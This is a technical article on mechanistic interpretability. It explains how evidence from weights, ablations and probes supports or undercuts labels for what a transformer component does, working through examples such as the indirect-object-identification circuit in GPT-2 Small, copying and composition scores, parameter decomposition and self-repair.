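# Combining evidence from weights, ablations and probes about what a network component does

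## The claim to be tested and the three kinds of evidence for it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Many of their findings are short statements about a single part, such as "this attention head copies names". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps behind such a statement. Researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize a role for each part, and then test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails the test, they may have misdescribed the part, or they may have divided the network in the wrong place, since one attention head can play several roles.

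A component's functional label is a name that researchers give it and a claim about what it does. A component can be any part of the network under study, from a whole layer down to a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations, the numbers the network produces while it runs. Researchers can test the label in three ways. They can study the component's weights, the numbers fixed by training, to work out what it could compute. They can remove the component, which is called ablation, or overwrite its activations, and measure how the output changes. They can also train a small predictor, called a probe, to recover some fact about the input from the component's activations. If the results contradict one another, the label is in question.

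### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts at each position which token comes next. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use to test their methods, has 124 million parameters in 12 layers.

For every position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this fact. At any depth $\ell$ the stream is the initial encoding plus everything that the layers so far have added:

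$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of the attention layer and $m_k$ the output of the MLP layer at depth $k$. One can take a sum apart term by term, which is why it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. (There is a wrinkle. The model rescales the stream before each layer and before the final readout, a step called layer normalisation, so the terms add up cleanly only if one holds that scale fixed.)

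An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. The attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so "head 9.9" is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

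After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities.

A head's own computation splits in two. For a position $i$ and each position $j$ up to it, the head computes a score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ from the two residual vectors, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then adds to position $i$ the vector

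$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues call these two computations the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They showed that the two can be studied separately, because holding the attention weights fixed at their values from an earlier run makes the head's output a linear function of its input. The distinction matters for labeling a head, since one whose OV circuit copies whatever it receives will still copy no names if its QK circuit never directs attention to a name.

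### The task and the 2022 account of it

Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 Small. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. A rerun in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), with fewer names and sentences, gave 3.73, so the behaviour itself is not in dispute.

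Wang and colleagues explained it with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads are active at the second "John"; they attend to the first one and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject; 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads give to "John". The name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output. Eight backup name movers take over when researchers knock out the regular ones, so the logit difference falls by only 5 per cent. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit difference by writing against the name they attend to; later researchers gave them another label. The remaining classes, previous-token heads and induction heads, help detect the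 repetition. When the researchers replaced every head outside this circuit with its average output, 87 per cent of the logit difference survived. The circuit did less well in their hardest test, a search for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. They found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect.

Labels like these are easy to reuse, but the mechanism people attach to them can change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the IOI circuit generated by GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, in which the S-inhibition heads suppress the logit of the subject's name. In the 2022 account, these heads change where the name movers attend, and the name movers then affect the logits. Both versions fit the label, and under both, removing the heads should shift the prediction toward "John". Wang and colleagues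 could distinguish the two because they had overwritten only what these heads pass to the name movers' queries, the part of the attention score that comes from the end of the sentence, and the logit difference still dropped.

### What "head 9.9 is a name mover" asserts

The label combines three claims: the head's weights can copy a name (capacity), the model's output depends on this copying (use), and the head's activations encode the name (content).

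To test capacity, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at name tokens just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. It was in more than 95 per cent of 1,000 samples for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This test does not strictly use the weights alone, since each name is first run through the start of the model.

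The researchers tested use by path patching. They replaced what the head sends directly to the logits with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names, kept the other heads as they were, and saw a large drop in the logit difference. To test content, they projected the head's output onto each name's direction in $W_U$. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output lay along that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples.

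Later work with other tools supports this, though the evidence is limited. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. On an example sentence and a variant of it, the directions that matched the name-mover role belonged to heads 9.6 and 9.9.

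Not every label in the 2022 paper has this much evidence. For the duplicate-token heads, the researchers had patching results and attention patterns on random tokens, but they said they had not had time to check the weights.

Other fields also distinguish between content and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 proposal that a system represents a feature in a task only if its activations carry information about the feature and the system uses that information to perform the task. Capacity is a separate matter, which researchers can examine because they can inspect a network's weights.

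None of the three claims implies the others. Some invented cases make this plain.

Suppose a head's OV circuit copies names perfectly, so that putting all its attention on "Mary" would raise the logit of "Mary" by 10. But its QK circuit responds only to a formatting code that never appears in ordinary prose, and on English sentences the head puts 0.999 of its attention on the first word, such as "When". The logit of "Mary" then rises by at most 10 × 0.001, or 0.01, so the head's ability to copy names has almost no effect on English text.

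Suppose a head writes a vector $u$ at the end of the sentence if the subject is John and $-u$ if it is Mary, but every later weight matrix, including the unembedding, maps $u$ to zero. A probe on the head's output recovers the subject every time. Deleting the output changes no logit (ignoring layer normalisation), because the model doesn't use the information that the probe recovers.

A model can depend on a component even when a linear probe cannot read the relevant information from its output. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is +1 if the sentence names Mary first and −1 if it names John first. The second is +1 if Mary is the subject of the last clause and −1 if John is. A later MLP layer multiplies them. A product of +1 means that the subject was named first, so the answer is the second name, and a product of −1 means that the answer is the first name. The model's choice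 depends entirely on this component, because the later layer cannot distinguish the cases if the component's output is replaced with zeros. Now suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the two numbers to predict whether the answer is the first or second name. The four possible outputs form the corners of a square, with matching answers at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the two answers. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression learns weights of zero and does no better than chance.

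That null result would be a poor reason to drop the component from the account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists concluding "not encoded" from low probe accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing. A nonlinear probe would succeed here, but it would be doing the multiplication itself, so its success would not show that the component had already done it.

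### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: from the weights, with no input run through the network | What could the component compute? | The weights implement the operation, for example by mapping a name to a higher logit for the same name | Whether ordinary inputs ever trigger the operation, and whether the output depends on it |
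| Causal: from changing the component's activity and measuring the output | Does the behaviour depend on the component? | The output changes with the component, on the inputs and with the replacement values in the test | What the component computes or carries, and whether the replacement itself disturbed the model |
| Representational: from the component's activations | What information does it carry, and in what form? | A predictor of the given type can recover the variable | Whether any later component uses the variable, and whether the predictor constructed it |

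The division comes from *Evidence Families*, a page of the online Mechanistic Validity framework. The framework has six families; the other three cover the behaviour of whole circuits, amounts of information, and the reliability of the measurements. The families classify evidence rather than tools, so one experiment can supply two kinds. For instance, swapping part of an activation between two inputs gives evidence about both content and use.

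Suppose a researcher ablates a head, finds an effect, and then confirms it by patching in activations from another sentence. The second result adds less support than it seems to, because the same error may well affect both. Either intervention can put the model into states it would not reach by itself, and either can miss a component whose loss other components cover. An analysis of the OV matrix avoids both problems because it runs no input. It can lead the researcher to credit a head with an operation that no natural text triggers, but an ablation would expose that kind of mistake.

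Suppose each test wrongly supports a false label one time in five. Two tests will both support the false label one time in 25 if their errors are unrelated, but still one time in five if their errors always coincide, in which case the second test adds nothing. Real pairs of tests fall somewhere between, even when they come from different rows of the table. For example, the copying test on head 9.9 and the projection of its output onto name directions both use the unembedding matrix. If that matrix were a poor guide to the effect of the head's output in later layers, both results would be inaccurate. The path-patching result does not depend on that assumption, because path patching measures the model's actual output.

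The results also have to concern the same operation, which is easy to overlook when all of them are positive. For example, the output of the S-inhibition heads contains the subject's name, and the model's answer depends heavily on these heads, but those two results don't show that the answer depends on the name. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the output, the subject's name and the position of its first occurrence, and reversed them one at a time. Reversing the name alone reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position alone reduced it to −0.99, so that the model favoured "John". The name has some effect, but most of the effect of ablating these heads would come from losing the position signal.

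## What the weights show about a component

In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, one can multiply out a head's weights until both ends of the product are tokens. Elhage and colleagues did this for small models that they had trained for the purpose. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, which turns a token into a residual vector, the product for what the head writes is

$$M_{OV} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

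Each column of this table stands for a token the head might attend to, and each row for a token whose logit might change. An entry gives the change in the row's logit when the head puts all its attention on the column's token. The corresponding table for attention is

$$M_{QK} = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_E$$

In this table, the rows are the tokens the head attends from, the columns are the tokens it attends to, and the entries are attention scores before the softmax. Computing the tables requires no input text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers either look up the largest entries or summarize the table in a few numbers.

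The largest entries can reveal mistakes that the model will make. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV table depends only on the attended token, "keep", so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

### A three-token example

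Take a vocabulary of "Mary", "John" and "the", in that order, and a head with this OV table:

$$M_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the head attends fully to "Mary", it adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and leaves the other logits unchanged, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The head therefore copies the token it attends to. If every 2 were −2, attending to "Mary" would lower its logit by 2, and the head would suppress whatever it attended to.

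The size of the effect depends on the QK table. Suppose the text is "Mary the" and the head, attending from "the", gives "Mary" a score of 4.6 and "the" itself a score of 0. The softmax puts 99 per cent of the attention on "Mary", so its logit rises by 1.98. If the two scores are swapped, "Mary" gets 1 per cent of the attention, its logit rises by 0.02, and its odds against "John" grow by only 2 per cent. The other 99 per cent falls on "the", so the head mostly copies "the" instead. *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition*, another page of the Mechanistic Validity framework, therefore requires a complete explanation of a circuit to account for both the OV and QK halves.

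A negative OV table is ambiguous in the same way. Elhage and colleagues found heads with strongly negative OV matrices that attended mainly to the current token, and suggested that they might be clearing old information from the residual stream. So a head with −2 on the diagonal could be suppressing a name from earlier in the sentence or erasing information about the current token, depending on where it attends.

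### Scores for copying

To find copying heads without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV table is a mixture of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue therefore means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits. One can condense the eigenvalues into a single number between −1 and 1:

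$$s = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The copying table above scores 1 and its negative scores −1. A table in which "Mary" raises "John", "John" raises "the" and "the" raises "Mary", each by 2, scores 0 because its eigenvalues (2 and −1 ± 1.73i) add up to zero. A head with this table affects the logits just as strongly, but it doesn't copy. The score takes little compute because the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a 64 × 64 matrix is enough for a head with 64 internal dimensions. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads were classified as copying heads, and the largest entries in their tables were consistent with this.

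A perfect score still does not guarantee that every token copies itself. Consider a two-token table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so $s = 1$. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Elhage and colleagues warned about such cases and considered two alternatives: looking at the diagonal, which gives each token's effect on itself, and counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit, or at least ranks itself among the top $k$. Only one of the two tokens here passes the top-1 test. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers for copying with a top-5 count restricted to names, which suits a label about names better than an average over the whole vocabulary would.

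None of these scores settles what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carry over gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose a pronoun or a verb form. A top-$k$ count could easily miss such a head, because the token whose logit it raises most may not be the one it attended to.

### Scores for composition between heads

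Weights can also show whether a later head is built to read what an earlier head writes. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the two heads' matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For the keys of a later head $h_2$ and the output of an earlier head $h_1$, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

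where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Transposing $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ gives the score for queries, and putting $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ in its place gives the score for values. If each head read only one direction and wrote only one, the score would be the absolute cosine of the angle between what $h_1$ writes and what $h_2$ reads. Random matrices do not score exactly zero (two random directions in 768 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.03 on average), so the researchers subtracted the score expected by chance.

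In a two-layer model, the scores pointed to one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads that read its output through their keys. This suggested that the first head labels each position with the token before it. A second-layer head could then attend to a position whose label matches the current token and copy the token there. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in the text, the second-layer head predicts "Potter" at the next "Harry". Elhage and colleagues called these second-layer heads induction heads, and the IOI circuit contains some.

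The researchers then checked the mechanism against the weights. It requires the path through the previous-token head to match equal tokens and the OV table to copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Both did in all the induction heads. The researchers considered whether this check was circular, since they had selected these heads by composition score. But that score measures size and ignores sign, so a high score did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. The heads also attended as predicted on repeated sequences of random tokens, which is evidence from running the model.

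However, part of the weight evidence was wrong. After publication, the researchers found that their software had rearranged the matrix products in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not Frobenius norms. The corrected scores showed more composition, with two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The induction label still held, but the claim that only one first-layer head mattered to the induction heads was false.

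### How weights mislead

Apart from unused capacity, there are several ways for the tables themselves to be wrong.

Layer normalisation causes some of the trouble. It subtracts the mean of the residual vector, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can combine with the neighbouring weights, and a table that omits the learned scales is incorrect. The division depends on the input, so if the residual vector's standard deviation is four times larger in one sentence than in another, the same head output counts for a quarter as much in the first. Within one sentence, the division does not change the relative sizes of a single head's effects on the logits, but it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

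A larger problem is that $W_E$ describes a head's input only in the first attention layer. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small receives the embedding plus the output of nine attention layers and nine MLP layers. In principle, one can write out every path through the attention layers. With 12 heads per layer, an attention score in the second layer is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms, because the query and the key can each come straight from the embedding or through any of 12 heads. For a head in the tenth layer, there are $13^9$ paths, or about 10 billion, for the query and as many for the key. The weights can't be multiplied through an MLP layer at all, because it applies a nonlinear function. Wang and colleagues' copying test, which starts just after the first MLP layer, leaves out everything between there and layer 9.

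The product can also leave out position. Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. For two tokens $\tau$ positions apart, the attention matrix is $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is correct only for a token attending to itself, so it may not show that a head attends more strongly to the previous token.

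Some weights also have no effect on real inputs. They arise because the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, if three features are stored in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, a component that reads along the first feature's direction also has a weight of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, on each of the other two. If those two features never occur where the component operates, these weights have no effect, but in a table of weights they look just like inhibitory connections.

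Small weights can mislead too. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair. In that case, the zero is poor evidence about the layer, even though it is good evidence about the head.

### Splitting the weights into parts

All of these tables take the head as the unit, though one computation may be spread over several heads. Parameter decomposition looks for other units in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

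$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Part $c$ reads the input along the direction $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, to allow for superposition. The same matrix can be written as a sum of such parts in many ways. Even the 2 × 2 identity matrix splits into two parts along any pair of perpendicular axes, and the matrix gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

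The researchers, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire or the MATS research programme, use ablation to choose among the ways of writing a weight matrix as a sum of parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains a second network to give each part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. Scaling down a part with importance 0 by any amount should leave the model's output unchanged, while a part with importance 1 can't be scaled down at all. During training, the method scales down the parts rated unimportant, partly at random and partly by searching for the combination that changes the output most, and penalizes any change that results. Further penalties limit how many parts are important at each token, how often any one part is important, and how much the sum of the parts differs from the original matrix.

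The unimportant parts must be removable in every combination. If the method only had to reproduce the output with all of them removed at once, it could score perfectly without describing the model, by creating a separate part for each training text that gives the right output for that text. Testing other combinations rules this out, because leaving on some of the parts made for other texts would ruin the output.

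Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced most of these ideas. Researchers tested both methods mainly on toy models with known mechanisms, though one group applied the stochastic version to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. VPD added the search for damaging combinations and the penalty on frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues used it on a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 of its matrices other than the embedding and unembedding. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and an average token needed 205.

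How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what one removes. The original model's loss, its average prediction error, is 2.71. With all the parts in place it is 2.72, and with random scaling of the unimportant ones it is 2.84. When the researchers kept only the important parts, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The rise to 3.02 is larger than it looks, because the model had already reached that loss after 8 per cent of its training. The search for damaging combinations did much more harm. After 20 steps, the output distribution had moved 0.83 from the original (measured by KL divergence), and after 320 steps it had moved 40.2. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67.2. So the label "unimportant" is fair under random ablation but not under a determined search. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, since a search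 can add up tiny interference effects that would otherwise rarely combine, but they say they would like more robustness than they have.

### What the parts recovered

The clearest result is that the label "previous-token" fits a pair of parts found by VPD better than it fits a single attention head. Head 1 in layer 1 of this model passes the usual test for a previous-token head, with about 60 per cent of its attention on the token before. VPD found one query part and one key part that were important on nearly every token and spread over several heads. Multiplying the two, with the rotation included, gave strong attention at short distances and weak or negative attention further back, in head 1 and in other heads. When the researchers ablated the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.

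Another query part responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Removing it usually has an effect only when "it", "there" or a similar word comes earlier, as in "there is". When the verb follows "she", the part responds just as strongly, but there is no matching key, so it has little effect on attention. This is another example of unused capacity, in part of a head rather than a whole one.

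The researchers also looked for the parts behind single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six parts raised this to 0.895, and their roles seemed easy to explain. Some carry forward the information that "princess" is female, and others respond to the verb "lost" by predicting a pronoun. But when the researchers searched for damaging combinations among the parts they had left out, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 parts, it stayed at 0.443. The six parts can produce the answer, but many others help suppress competing answers.

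Whether the method works on larger models is in dispute. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They gave a language model four texts on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20 per cent of the time for VPD's parts, which is chance, and 62 per cent of the time for parts from their own method. The comparison may be unfair to VPD, because Cao and colleagues count a part as active whenever its importance is above zero, and Bushnaq and colleagues had found that scores on this kind of test improve drastically if one ignores importances below 0.1.

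Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone do not determine which parts the model uses, so their method learns a set of activation features together with the weight parts. Each part switches on with one feature. On GPT-2 Small, the method found parts that match several roles in the IOI circuit, including a duplicate-token part in head 3.0 and an induction part in head 5.5, both of which feed an S-inhibition part in head 8.6. The training did not use the 2022 labels, so the match is some evidence for them.

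That support does not come from the weights alone, and the same is true of VPD. Its parts consist of weights, but VPD selects them by running text through the model and measuring how ablation changes the output. A VPD part is therefore largely causal evidence for the kind of text used in training, and ablating it again on similar text adds little. Ablating the previous-token query part added more, because the experiment measured attention patterns, which VPD had not been trained to preserve. Cao and colleagues' method overlaps with representational evidence instead. It trains a part to switch on with a feature, so a probe that recovers that feature is hardly an independent check on the part.

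## What ablation and patching show about a component

What an ablation shows depends on what the researcher puts in place of the component's output, because each replacement poses a different question.

| Kind of ablation | What replaces the output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing at all? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a dataset | What depends on how its output varies within that dataset? |
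| Resample | Its output on another input, drawn at random | What happens if it carries information about the wrong text? |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input that differs in one respect, such as the names | What depends on the difference between the two inputs? |
| Optimal | The constant vector that harms the model's predictions least | How well can the rest of the model do with no information from the component? |

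Resample ablation and counterfactual ablation are both forms of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can give very different results even for a component that outputs a single number. Suppose it outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and later layers subtract 10, leaving −1 or +1 to affect the prediction. Zero ablation changes the output by 9 or 11, for a mean squared error of 101. Mean ablation replaces the output with 10, for an error of 1. Resampling gives the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, for an error of 2. In general, if the output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and everything after it is linear, the three errors are $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$. In this example, 100 of the 101 in the zero-ablation error comes from removing a constant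 that carries no information about the input.

In a linear model, the mean of a component's output is the best constant to replace it with under squared error, but this is not necessarily true in a transformer. For example, a head that copies one of two names may write one of two very different vectors. Their average may be a vector that the head never writes and that later layers handle badly.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can raise the loss. The replacement deletes information the model needed, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may make later layers treat the sentence as a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Their method uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement with the lowest loss. No other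 replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. So if zero, mean or resample ablation raises the loss more than the optimal constant does, the excess must come from spoofing.

The excess was large on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, where the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11 per cent of its loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent of its loss under resampling and 33 per cent of its loss under mean ablation. The ranking of components also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation and found rank correlations of 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

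Optimal ablation can also underestimate a component's importance. If a head writes the same vector on every IOI sentence and the model needs that vector, the best constant is the vector itself, so the measured increase in loss is zero. Mean ablation over IOI sentences has the same problem. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence, and so would mean ablation over general text if the head writes something else there.

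Whether an ablation has a large effect sometimes depends on what replaces the component's output. In a small 2026 experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, zero-ablating one head cut the activity of a sparse-autoencoder feature for repeated phrases by 57 per cent, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7 per cent. The qualitative result held for three separately trained autoencoders, but the figures come from one run on one layer. Perhaps the feature depends on the head's average output, or perhaps the zeros put the model into a state it never normally reaches. Either way, the 57 per cent drop is poor evidence that the head supplies the feature with information about when a phrase repeats.

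### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers patch in two directions. They can start from a normal run and replace the component's activation with one that disrupts it. If the behaviour fails, the component is necessary for it, at least under that replacement. Or they can start from a corrupted input, on which the model no longer gives the answer, and copy in the component's activation from the normal run. If the answer returns, the component is sufficient to restore it, given everything the corrupted run still computes correctly. To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, researchers keep the circuit and ablate the rest of the model, as Wang and colleagues did with their IOI circuit.

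A component can pass one test and fail the other:

| How two heads combine | Damage one head | Restore one head | Verdict on each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for the answer | Answer survives | Answer returns | Sufficient, not necessary |
| The answer requires both | Answer fails | Answer does not return | Necessary, not sufficient |

A search that only damages components will miss both heads in the first row. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mentions this problem in its review of earlier work.

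*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports such a case in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five pairs of IOI sentences, a search picked six heads or MLP layers whose activations would restore the right answer when copied into the run on the other sentence. For the pair with the names Anna and Mike, copying the six activations completely restored the model's preference, but setting the same six to zero on both sentences left 76 per cent of the original gap between the two sentences' scores. The six components were therefore sufficient to switch the answer, although most of the gap did not depend on them. For the pair with Mary and John, the same procedure left only 25 per cent of the gap, so the result for one pair would have poorly predicted the result for the other.

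Redundancy can cause such a mismatch, but patching and zero ablation can also disagree without it, because they measure different quantities. Suppose a component adds $\alpha_A$ to the score on sentence A and $\alpha_B$ on sentence B. Patching its activation from A into B changes the score by $\alpha_A - \alpha_B$, while zeroing it on B changes the score by $-\alpha_B$, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If the component adds 5 on both sentences, patching leaves the score unchanged and ablation lowers it by 5. If it adds 2 on A and 0 on B, patching raises the score by 2 and ablation on B leaves it unchanged.

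The results of restoration tests also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. Li and Janson tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They corrupted the subject's tokens either by adding random noise or by replacing them with an optimal constant, then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 43 per cent of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered about 2 per cent on average. With noise, no group recovered more than 20 per cent, and the middle groups recovered 7 per cent. A researcher who used only noise would therefore have given the middle layers a bigger role, and the late layers a smaller one, than a researcher who used the constant.

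The score of an entire circuit is just as sensitive to the ablation method. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits separately under each kind of ablation. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32 per cent less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent less than under mean ablation and 88 per cent less than under resampling. The method also changed how the 2022 circuit compared with the best alternatives. Under the three older methods, the search found smaller circuits with about 85 per cent less loss than the 2022 circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less. A faithfulness score therefore describes a circuit together with an ablation method, and one can't compare scores from different methods.

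Showing that a component is necessary or sufficient for a task does not show that it is specific to that task. If zeroing an early MLP layer ruins the model's answers on IOI, it may well ruin its answers on everything else, in which case a label that mentions names would be unjustified. To test specificity, a researcher can run the same ablation on other tasks and ablate other components of similar size on the same task. The Gemma-2-2B experiment included the second comparison. Ablating the 50 features most active on repeated sequences lowered accuracy on those sequences by 10 percentage points, while ablating 50 random features lowered it by less than one. This shows that the 50 features matter more than most for copying repeated text, but not whether they also matter for other tasks.

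### How later components hide a loss

Ablating a component can leave the output mostly unchanged even if the component was contributing to it, because later components compensate by changing what they write. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

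"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when it is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is resampled and the rest of the model can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were only weakly correlated. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its contribution and may also disrupt the layers that read from it.

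To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in a normal run, then ablated one layer and recorded the effects again. Layers before the ablated one can't change, so any difference must arise later. In one sample run they ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose, while the other attention layers stayed almost the same. Some MLP layers that had been writing against the answer did so less. Both changes made up for part of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off components at random during training and would have been the obvious explanation, since it trains a model to tolerate missing parts.

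Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

The same subtraction works for a logit difference. Take a head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", followed by heads that add 0.7 more once it is gone:

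| Source | Normal run | Head ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Later heads | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 |

The ablation shows a drop of 0.3, and self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. The 0.3 measures how much worse the model does without the head, but treating it as the head's contribution underestimates what the head writes by more than a factor of three. To recover the 1.0, one can ablate the head again while holding all later components at their values from the normal run. This second figure leaves out whatever the head contributes through those later components.

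Rushing and Nanda's results rule out a fixed correction for turning one figure into the other. They resampled individual heads of Pythia-1B, an open research model, over a million tokens of its training data. Many heads showed self-repair on average, though it was usually incomplete. But the amount varied greatly between single tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better with the head ablated.

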